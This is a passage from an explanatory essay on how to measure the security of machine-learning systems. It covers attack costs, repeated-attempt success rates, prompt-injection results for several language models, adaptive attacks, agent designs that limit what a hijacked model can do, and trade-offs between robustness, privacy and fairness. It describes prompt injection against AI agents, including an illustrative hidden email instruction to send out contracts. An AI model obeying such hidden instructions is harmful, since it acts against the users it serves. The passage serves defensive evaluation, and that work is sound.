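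The attacker's gain also differs from the victim's loss. A spammer who earns $30 may waste thousands of people's time, and a buyer has to weigh that loss separately. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes a framework that expresses resources, labour and the expected costs of attacks in dollars. Very different defences can then be compared in the same unit, if someone can estimate how often attacks will happen.

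### What to count

In July 2022, a working group at Schloss Dagstuhl discussed how to measure the cost of attacks, under the title "Letting attackers pay for the beer". *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, includes its conclusions. The group thought that the usual test, which gives the attacker the model and unlimited time, was often the wrong one for security. In many real settings, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and has limited time or money. The members knew of no close analysis of whether some defences that fail the usual test would still take a lot of time or money to beat under these conditions.

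Several things affect the cost of an attack. An attacker may be able to save queries by doing more computing on a model of his own. He needs fewer queries if the system returns its confidence as well as its decision. If the service bans accounts that submit many slightly different versions of the same input, he needs more accounts, and the defender has to detect fake accounts, as in Byzantine-robust training.

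The attacker's goal determines which statistic to use. Suppose getting a picture past a content filter takes a median of 10,000 queries, but one picture in 100 needs only 20. Someone who has to upload one particular picture should expect to need about 10,000 queries, so the median is the right figure for him. Someone with a large collection who doesn't mind which picture gets through can try 20 queries on each, and will need about 100 pictures, or 2,000 queries, before one succeeds. The number of queries he needs depends on the easiest few per cent of pictures.

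The group concluded that no measure of cost is right for every case, but that the average or median number of queries for a given input would be useful in most. It advised against including costs that are harder to measure unless a real application required them.

Two members of the group then co-wrote a paper that partly disagrees with this, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). It analyses a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords, past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. If time costs more than queries, as it usually does for criminals, the third-place team's attack may have been cheaper. Apruzzese and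 colleagues therefore call it an oversimplification to measure cost by queries alone.

Researchers rarely measure anything else. The same study found 88 papers about attacks on machine learning among 1,549 from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and they counted expenses but not human work.

The study's other main claim, which its title refers to, is that real attackers use simple methods. It found no case in a public database of AI incidents in which an attacker had used gradients. It also used data from a security company whose phishing detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in one month. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the phishers had used tricks that have been around for decades. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based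 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited the lack of evidence for gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors, and argued that most defences against them have large downsides there and little benefit.

This is good evidence of what the cheapest attack was in 2022. It is weaker evidence of what attackers would do if defenders blocked the old tricks, since attackers would presumably move to the next cheapest method. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit they can't prove that nobody uses gradients. A successful gradient-based attack might never reach an incident database.

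Their description of Facebook's spam detection shows why a cost per query for the model alone can mislead. The system has four layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker may be unable to tell which message triggered the response. Someone who tested only the last layer's model would underestimate how hard it is to get spam onto Facebook.

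### From one attempt to a hundred

For language models and agents, developers usually report the attack success rate, which means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Even if the success rate is 0.1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is still 9.5%.

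Real attempts are seldom independent, most commonly because some targets are easier than others. If half of an agent's tasks are immune to an attack, and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time, the average success rate over single attempts is 1%, as before. But after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in only 43% of tasks, because attempts on the immune half never succeed.

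According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, prompt injections (hidden instructions) against Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% in ten and 99% in 100. A model with a single-attempt rate of only 1% would also reach 63% in 100 attempts if they were independent, so a buyer can't tell from a single-attempt figure which of two models will hold out longer against a persistent attacker.

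Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If he learns from each failure, his later attempts improve and the formula underestimates his chances. If the defender blocks him after three suspicious messages, the formula overestimates them. If a system always gives the same response to the same input, repeating a failed attack achieves nothing.

The single-attempt success rate matters in real attacks when the attacker doesn't care whom he hits. Suppose he hides an instruction on a web page that 10,000 people's agents read, and it works 0.2% of the time. He can expect to hijack 20 agents with only one attempt on each, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

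The success rate p also affects the average cost of a successful attack. An attacker who tries a new target each time needs 1/p attempts per success on average. If each attempt costs one cent, reducing p from 0.5% to 0.2% raises the average cost of a success from $2 to $5. That is an improvement, but it won't deter an attacker who earns $100 from each hijacked agent.

### System cards in 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave prompt injection success rates by setting, by number of attempts, and with or without additional safeguards. It later wrote, in an article on Opus 4.8, that other developers' cards did not separate the results by setting.

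The July 2026 card for Opus 5 also covers competitors' models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark. The table below combines these results with the earlier figures. A dash means the news reports don't give a number.

| Model | Test | 1 attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
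| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | – | 57.1% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards | 2.09% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
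| Muse Spark (Meta) | Indirect injection benchmark | – | 16.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Indirect injection benchmark | – | 20.0% in 15 |

The last four rows allow a mostly fair comparison, because the models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools and operating a computer, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes. These partners make the results more credible, although Anthropic still helped design a test in which it competes. A buyer would also want to know which models the attacks were first developed against, since attacks tend to work best on the models they were designed for.

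Comparisons between the other rows are much less reliable. The attack success rate in coding was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0% for Opus 4.6, but we can't tell from these figures whether the newer model is weaker or faced a harder test. Opus 4.8's single-attempt results differ by a factor of 14 between the benchmark and an adaptive attacker in a coding environment. Against Opus 4.6, attacks had no successes in 200 attempts in one setting and succeeded in most cases in another.

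TechFeed reports that the new benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but it also makes progress over time hard to follow, because we can't compare Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts with the 33.6% after ten that Opus 4.5 had in its own test.

Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If these scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true share of vulnerable scenarios would be below 2.3% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers like those in the test. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

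These figures can help readers choose between models in settings close to those tested, but they are not guarantees, because a better attack could raise any of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

### Why adaptive attacks make comparison harder

In a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, defences that had done well on fixed tests did far worse against adaptive attacks. This is a reason to test every defence with adaptive attacks, but the results are hard to compare because each attack is specific to one defence and one environment. If attack A gets past defence A 30% of the time, and attack B gets past defence B 10% of the time, defence B may be better, or the designers of attack B may have been less skilled or had less time. A working group at Dagstuhl discussed this problem in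 November 2025, and *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, includes its report.

The group saw further problems with current benchmarks. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so results are noisy. Developers can easily swap in a new model, which may have been trained on the benchmark and so may do better on the test than in use. Many benchmarks also place more restrictions on attackers than they would face in practice.

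In an informal check, the group found that many test cases in existing benchmarks succeeded or failed together. Limits such as the 2.3% above are too low when this happens. If the 129 browser scenarios fell into 13 groups, and every scenario in a group always had the same result, there would be only 13 independent observations, and the 95% limit would rise to about 21%.

The group recommended that testers run several adaptive versions of each attack. It also said that benchmarks should keep a fixed structure but change their content, so that models can't learn the answers in training, and that researchers should keep publishing new benchmarks. It wanted attacks and defences to fit into standard testing software, so that anyone can try a new attack on all the existing defences. It also wanted small sets of especially informative cases for quick tests, and tests of complete agents as well as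 of single injections.

These steps would make tests fairer and harder to game, but they don't fully solve the problem of comparing defences, because somebody still has to adapt the attack to each one. Fixing the attackers' budget could help. Testers could give equally skilled teams the same money and time to break each defence, using any attack they choose, and compare what they achieve. Cryptographers do something similar when they rate ciphers by the work that the best known attack requires, whatever that attack is.

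The group called for research on attack budgets in terms of cost, time and how noticeable an attack is, but it warned against using economic arguments to limit benchmarks artificially. That caution seems right, because a tester who excludes an attack that costs $10,000 today will miss it if the price falls to $10.

### Limits built into the system

Above all, the group wanted defences that are secure by design. Most of the defences in this section try to make a model less likely to obey a hidden instruction. The alternative is to build the agent so that it can't do certain kinds of harm even if the model obeys one.

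Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send documents. In one design, a first model turns the user's request into a list of steps before it sees any email. A second model reads the emails but can't use tools. An ordinary program carries out the steps and checks each one against fixed rules. One rule is that documents may go only to addresses the user has typed.

An attacker who hides "send the contracts to this address" in an email may well fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program would reject the address. If the program is correct and its rules cover every way in which data can leave, this attack's success rate is zero, however many attempts the attacker makes. The guarantee holds for any wording and doesn't depend on how good the models are, so a developer can replace them without testing this property again.

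The guarantee covers only what the rules cover. The hidden text could still make the second model report that an invoice is due tomorrow, and the user might then pay it. If the user asks the assistant to send a colleague "the file mentioned in this email", the attacker may be able to choose the file, though not who receives it. The buyer still has to rely on attack success rates for harms like these.

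Such rules also prevent some useful work. If a user writes "do whatever my accountant asks in this email", the first model can't list the steps in advance, because they depend on text it isn't allowed to see. Two agents with proven limits may differ in what they prevent and in what they can still do. A buyer needs to know the exact rules and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes under them, because an agent that can't send anything would satisfy every rule about where documents may go.

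## Why one number may not be enough

A buyer comparing two systems may not be able to judge which is more secure from a single score. The ranking can change with the attack budget, a defence against one attack can make another easier, and somebody has to decide how much each kind of harm counts.

### Curves that cross

Suppose a company draws security evaluation curves for two defences of an image classifier. The figures here are invented:

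| Largest change to each colour value (out of 255 steps) | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 87% |
| 2 | 82% | 79% |
| 4 | 66% | 71% |
| 8 | 34% | 55% |
| 12 | 10% | 38% |

A is better against changes of up to nearly three steps, and B is better against larger ones. Which has the higher average depends on the range of budgets chosen. Over the first three rows, A averages 81% and B 79%, but over all five, A averages 57% and B 66%.

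Choosing between A and B requires knowing the setting. Suppose attackers always use a budget of 8 and all errors are equally harmful. If 10% of inputs are attacks, A is right 88.9% of the time and B 83.8%. B is the better choice when attacks exceed about 28% of inputs. A shop that sorts its own product photos should therefore buy A, while a site that is constantly tested by pirates might prefer B.

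If the curves of two defences don't cross, one defence is better at every budget, so every average ranks them the same way and a single number is harmless. But buyers need to see the curves to know whether they cross.

### Robust to one change, vulnerable to another

The ranking can also depend on the kind of change, even when every budget is fixed. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, for some data, a classifier that withstands one particular kind of attack cannot also withstand another.

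In a version of their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature is also +1 or −1 and usually equals the label. Each input also has 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can use the strong feature or add up the weak ones. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

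One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but enough to move the sum of the weak features from 300 to −300. The other attacker may change the features by a total of 2. He can flip the strong feature, but he barely affects the sum.

No classifier, however sophisticated, can do well against both attackers. Suppose the first attacker shifts the weak features of inputs labelled +1, and the second flips the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. The two groups then have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. The classifier's error rates against the two attackers must therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1. Kearns and Li's proof about poisoning also relied on making two situations look identical.

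Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for small changes to every pixel combined with rotations and shifts of the image. They note that the data in their proof are much simpler than real images, so they also ran experiments, including one on CIFAR-10. A model trained against small pixel changes kept 71% accuracy under those changes, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose for each image between a small pixel change and a rotation or shift. A model trained only against rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under small pixel changes.

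Training against both kinds of attack raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker could choose between them. That was a modest loss of about five points from the 71% that would have been possible without any conflict between the two. An attack left out of the training was a much larger danger.

The results on MNIST's handwritten digits were worse. Separate models did well against attacks under each of three kinds of limit on pixel changes, but a model trained against all three had a robust accuracy of only about 50%. This was partly because training had masked its gradient instead of making it resist some of the attacks.

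These figures are only upper bounds. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) warns that some of them might fall if the attacks started from several random points, though Tramèr and Boneh report 40 restarts for their gradient attacks on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

### Robustness that exposes training data

Better robustness can also mean worse privacy. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tests this with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a model's training data included a certain record. The paper tries the attack on models trained with six defences against evasion. Three train on attacked images, and three train on a proven bound for the worst case.

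All six defenses made the attacker's guessing easier. Song and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as twice the amount by which his accuracy exceeds 50%. Compared with undefended models, this advantage was up to 4.5 times as high on face images, twice as high on clothing images and 3.5 times as high on CIFAR-10.

Robust training tries to keep the model's answer stable in a small area around each image, but it can do this only for the training images, so each of them has more influence on the model. A published robust model for CIFAR-10 classified 99% of its training images correctly and 87% of new ones, while the undefended version scored 100% and 95%.

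Even a crude attack can use this difference. Suppose the attacker guesses that an image was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly, and that half the images he tests were in the training data. He is right 56% of the time for the robust model and 52.5% for the other model, so his advantage is 12% instead of 5%.

The multiples alone don't show how serious the leak is. An advantage of 2% that grows by a factor of 4.5 is still only 9%, but an advantage of 20% would become 90%. A buyer therefore needs the advantage itself.

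### Privacy against Byzantine robustness

Noise that protects honest participants' privacy also makes it harder to recognise dishonest ones. *Robustness, Efficiency, or Privacy* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) gives the example of an income survey in which people add random noise to their answers. Averaging the answers cancels most of the noise, but liars can skew the result. The median resists liars, but it cancels less of the noise and differs from the average when a few people earn far more than the rest.

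The same problem affects distributed training. Suppose n workers with m records each train a model with d parameters and don't trust the server, so they add noise to their own updates. For strongly convex problems, the error due to privacy alone is roughly

d / (ε²nm²).

If f of the workers are Byzantine, any method that is both private and robust has an additional error of at least roughly

(f/n) · 1 / (ε²m²).

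If the share of faulty workers stays the same, adding workers reduces only the first error. Suppose the model has ten parameters and a tenth of the workers are faulty. With 100 workers the two errors are equal, but with 10,000 the second is 100 times as large as the first.

This bound is less worrying for large models. The second error is f/d times the first, so with a million parameters (d) and ten attackers (f) it is negligible next to the error from privacy alone. But this is only a lower bound on the error, and the one aggregation rule that Allouah and colleagues describe as matching it takes time that grows exponentially with f. Faster rules, such as the median, lose more accuracy.

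Homomorphic encryption avoids the noise but is slow. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In one experiment with nine workers, averaging their encrypted updates took 1.1 seconds. In another, a robust rule took more than two minutes, even with a smaller model. Over 300 rounds of training, these times add up to about six minutes for averaging and ten hours for the robust rule.

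The conflict eases if the threat model is weaker. One system, which assumes that its two servers don't collude, trained a model of 270,000 parameters with 100 workers in about 100 seconds. It lost at most 3% in accuracy when a fifth of the workers were malicious.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to language models, which learn from huge amounts of unverified text. In one of Google's training sets, half the text was social media conversations and only 4% came from Wikipedia. The people who write this text also disagree with one another. Different people will complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, so a malicious answer can look like an ordinary opinion. A model that learns who writes what threatens the writers' privacy.

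El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training such a model securely is unlikely to be easier than securely estimating an average, because training consists largely of averaging gradients. Known lower bounds on the error of secure averages rise with more parameters and more varied users. They conclude that large models can't be both highly accurate and strongly secure.

This argument is plausible but not a proof, because a model can make good predictions even if many of its parameters are far from where they would otherwise be. A large error in the average gradient therefore may not make the model's answers equally poor. VaultGemma lost accuracy but remained usable, which fits a weaker version of the claim.

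### A survey of side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, collected results on how seven kinds of defence affect eight kinds of risk. For 14 of the 56 pairs they found no earlier work. These are some of the effects they report:

| Defence | Risks it reduces | Risks it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Membership inference, model theft, unequal accuracy between classes |
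| Removing outliers from training data | Poisoning, evasion | Membership inference, discrimination |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data | Evasion, discrimination |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Discrimination | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference |

Removing outliers can be self-defeating. A model tends to memorise unusual records, which makes them the easiest for an attacker to identify. If the developer deletes them and retrains the model, it memorises other records, which become easier to identify than before.

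Many of the effects also have exceptions. Differential privacy usually moves training examples closer to the decision boundary, which makes evasion easier, but one study found that with the right settings it can make a model more robust. Evidence on whether differential privacy helps against poisoning is mixed.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that most side effects come from overfitting and memorisation, and offer a method for predicting them. They list factors that both a defence and a risk depend on, such as the amount of training data or the distance from training examples to the decision boundary. If an effective defence is associated with a higher value of a factor, and a higher value of that factor is associated with a higher risk, the method predicts that the defence will increase the risk.

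For adversarial training and membership inference, four of the six shared factors in their table point to less leakage, although experiments found more. The method still gives the right answer because users are supposed to rely on the factor that matters most to the attack, but choosing that factor requires expert knowledge. The method seems more useful for deciding which pairs to test than for replacing the tests.

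Two defences can also interfere directly with each other. Some developers watermark a model by training it on a few examples that they have deliberately mislabelled, so that they can later recognise a stolen copy. This is a harmless form of poisoning, so a defence that removes poisoned examples may also remove the watermark.

Asokan's May 2025 talk, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, describes DEF\CON, a quick test for such conflicts. It checks whether one defence relies on a weakness that the other removes, and whether the second defence undoes the first one's changes. DEF\CON was 81% accurate on 30 combinations that nobody had tried before. Asokan still thought that using several defences at once was underexplored and needed more work.

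The theorems in this research hold as long as their assumptions do. Protecting privacy also still lowers accuracy, as VaultGemma and the 2026 experiments by Ramesh and colleagues show. Song and colleagues' multiples may not apply to language models, because they describe image classifiers from 2019. According to the report by Günnemann and colleagues, Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research warned at the Dagstuhl seminar in November 2025 that applying knowledge about privacy in older kinds of model to language models can lead to mistakes.

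### Ways of adding up

Suppose the buyer has measured everything and wants to combine the results. This invented example compares two spam filters, X and Y, against three attacks:

| Attack | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Success rate against X | Success rate against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | 20 | $10,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Poisoning that blocks customers' mail | 2 | $5,000 | 20% | 50% |
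| Leak of training mail | 1 | $100,000 | 2% | 8% |

The buyer could judge each filter by its worst result. X is then better, because the most successful attack on it works 20% of the time, compared with 50% for Y. X is also better if the buyer takes a weighted sum of the three attacks' success rates with equal weights, which gives 11% for X and 21% for Y.

Expected loss multiplies each success rate by the number of attempts and the harm, then adds up the results. It comes to $24,000 a year for X and $23,000 for Y, so now Y is better. But if a leak costs more than about $117,000, X is better again.

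How much harm a leak does is partly a value judgement. The company may count fines and lost customers but not the distress of the person whose letters became public. The number of attempts is also uncertain, because attackers respond to the defence. If people learn that poisoning works half the time against Y, more of them will try it.

Tramèr and Boneh found such a reversal in experiments with two MNIST models, one trained against small changes to every pixel and the other against larger changes to a few pixels. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of three kinds of change for each image, the first model's accuracy was 6.8% and the second's was zero. When they instead averaged the accuracy under each kind of change, the second model did better, with 43.0% against 38.2%. They consider the worst case more natural for security, which is reasonable if the attacker can use all three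 kinds of change.

A working group at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar described a similar choice for systems built on language models. Evaluators can look at the easiest way to attack a system (the weakest-link view) or add up the risk over every feasible way (the full attack-surface view).

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of exploiting one system's only weakness, and a 5% chance of exploiting each of another system's 20 weaknesses. The second system has the stronger weakest link, but an attacker who can try all 20 weaknesses has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the outcomes are independent. The weakest-link view is therefore appropriate when an attacker gets one attempt, but the attack-surface view is better when the attacker can keep trying.

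The group treats the two views as complementary. It also proposes a simple risk score that combines how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, a rough form of expected loss.

### Ranking without a total

Buyers can sometimes rank systems without weighing one harm against another. If system A is at least as good as system B on every measure and better on at least one, A is the better system whatever the weights. If each system is better on some measure, buyers can't rank them by this rule. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

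For example, suppose A has a robust accuracy of 60% and a privacy guarantee of ε = 2, B has 55% and ε = 8, and C has 70% and ε = 8. A and C are both better than B, so the buyer can rule out B. To choose between A and C, the buyer has to decide how much privacy to give up for ten more points of robust accuracy.

The rule becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If the measures were unrelated and ties didn't occur, one of two systems would be better on every measure half the time with two measures, but only 6% of the time with five and 0.2% with ten. Real measures often rise and fall together, which makes a clear winner more likely. Tramèr and Boneh found that most images were robust either to all the kinds of change they tried or to none.

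The natural alternative to a single score is a profile of several measures, each with its own threat model. Cryptographers already work this way when they state which game a scheme is secure in.

A profile can still miss attacks that combine several methods. Tramèr and Boneh tested their CIFAR-10 model against an attacker who could both rotate a photo and change its pixels slightly, within a shared budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Testing each attack separately would not have revealed this drop, so a profile should include some combined attacks.

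### The case for a single number

Supporters of a single number have a good reply: people have to choose anyway. A company that buys filter X instead of Y because of its expected losses is acting as if a leak costs at least $117,000, even if nobody wrote that figure down. Writing it down lets others question it, and helps the company make the same decision next year or notice that it has changed its mind.

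Regulators face a similar problem, since a product is either allowed on the market or not. They could avoid weights by setting a minimum for each measure, but choosing the minimums is also a value judgement. A product that narrowly missed one minimum would fail, however well it did on the other measures.

A single number works well when the setting is narrow and everyone accepts the test, as with mechanical safes. In *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security*, the report of a 2008 meeting in Berkeley, Evans describes the TL-30 rating for safes that can withstand 30 minutes of attack with certain mechanical and electrical tools. The rating combines a number with a threat model. A bank can compare the 30 minutes with how long its guards take to arrive.

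The safe rating works partly because drills and cutting tools improve slowly, whereas attacks on software can improve overnight and cost almost nothing to copy. Evans also notes that when a team of testers attacks a computer system, the result mainly shows how easily that team got in.

Expected loss is the best candidate for a general score, because it can put a leaked medical record and a blocked invoice on the same scale. But its accuracy depends on the estimates used to calculate it, and Evans describes the parameters of such economic metrics as somewhat arbitrary for most computing systems. Anyone who reports an expected loss should therefore also publish the estimates and show which ones would change the ranking if they were different.

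### Can anyone measure security at all?

The 43 researchers at the Berkeley meeting all agreed that universal laws for predicting a system's security would be wonderful to have, but they disagreed about whether such laws exist. Their working questions included whether anyone could formally define "more secure", and whether a change could provably make a system more secure in one sense without making it less secure in any other. A change has to meet that last condition to count as an improvement under a partial order, and the research on side effects shows how often defences fail to meet it.

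*Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) reviewed attempts to measure security between 1981 and 2008. It found that few researchers had checked their methods against data from real systems, and that many had borrowed assumptions from other fields, such as reliability engineering, without good evidence that they apply to security. Components often fail independently, for instance, but an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it everywhere at once.

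The same criticism applies to much of the research on learning systems. Benchmarks measure how models behave under attacks that researchers designed, but there is little evidence that a model with higher robust accuracy has fewer real break-ins.

In *Science, Security and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) object to security claims that nobody could refute. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. If someone claims that a measure is necessary for security, and a company without it never has a break-in, that person can always say the company was lucky.

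A good metric makes a claim specific enough to refute. "This model is secure" is impossible to refute, but a better attack could disprove the claim that "this model keeps at least 60% accuracy when each colour value changes by at most 8 steps". A combined score, such as 7.4 out of 10 for security, is harder to refute than the accuracy claim because it isn't clear what kind of attack would prove it wrong.

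### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality are among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It doesn't specify what level of each property is appropriate or require a combined score, so in effect it calls for a profile of separate properties.

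The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The US standards agency NIST discusses the conflicts more directly in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its 2025 guide to attacks and defences. NIST says developers can't maximise accuracy, robustness, fairness and the other qualities of a trustworthy system all at once. It also says published results often can't be compared because there aren't enough reliable benchmarks. It doesn't recommend a particular balance between these qualities, and expects each organisation to set priorities for its own system and use.
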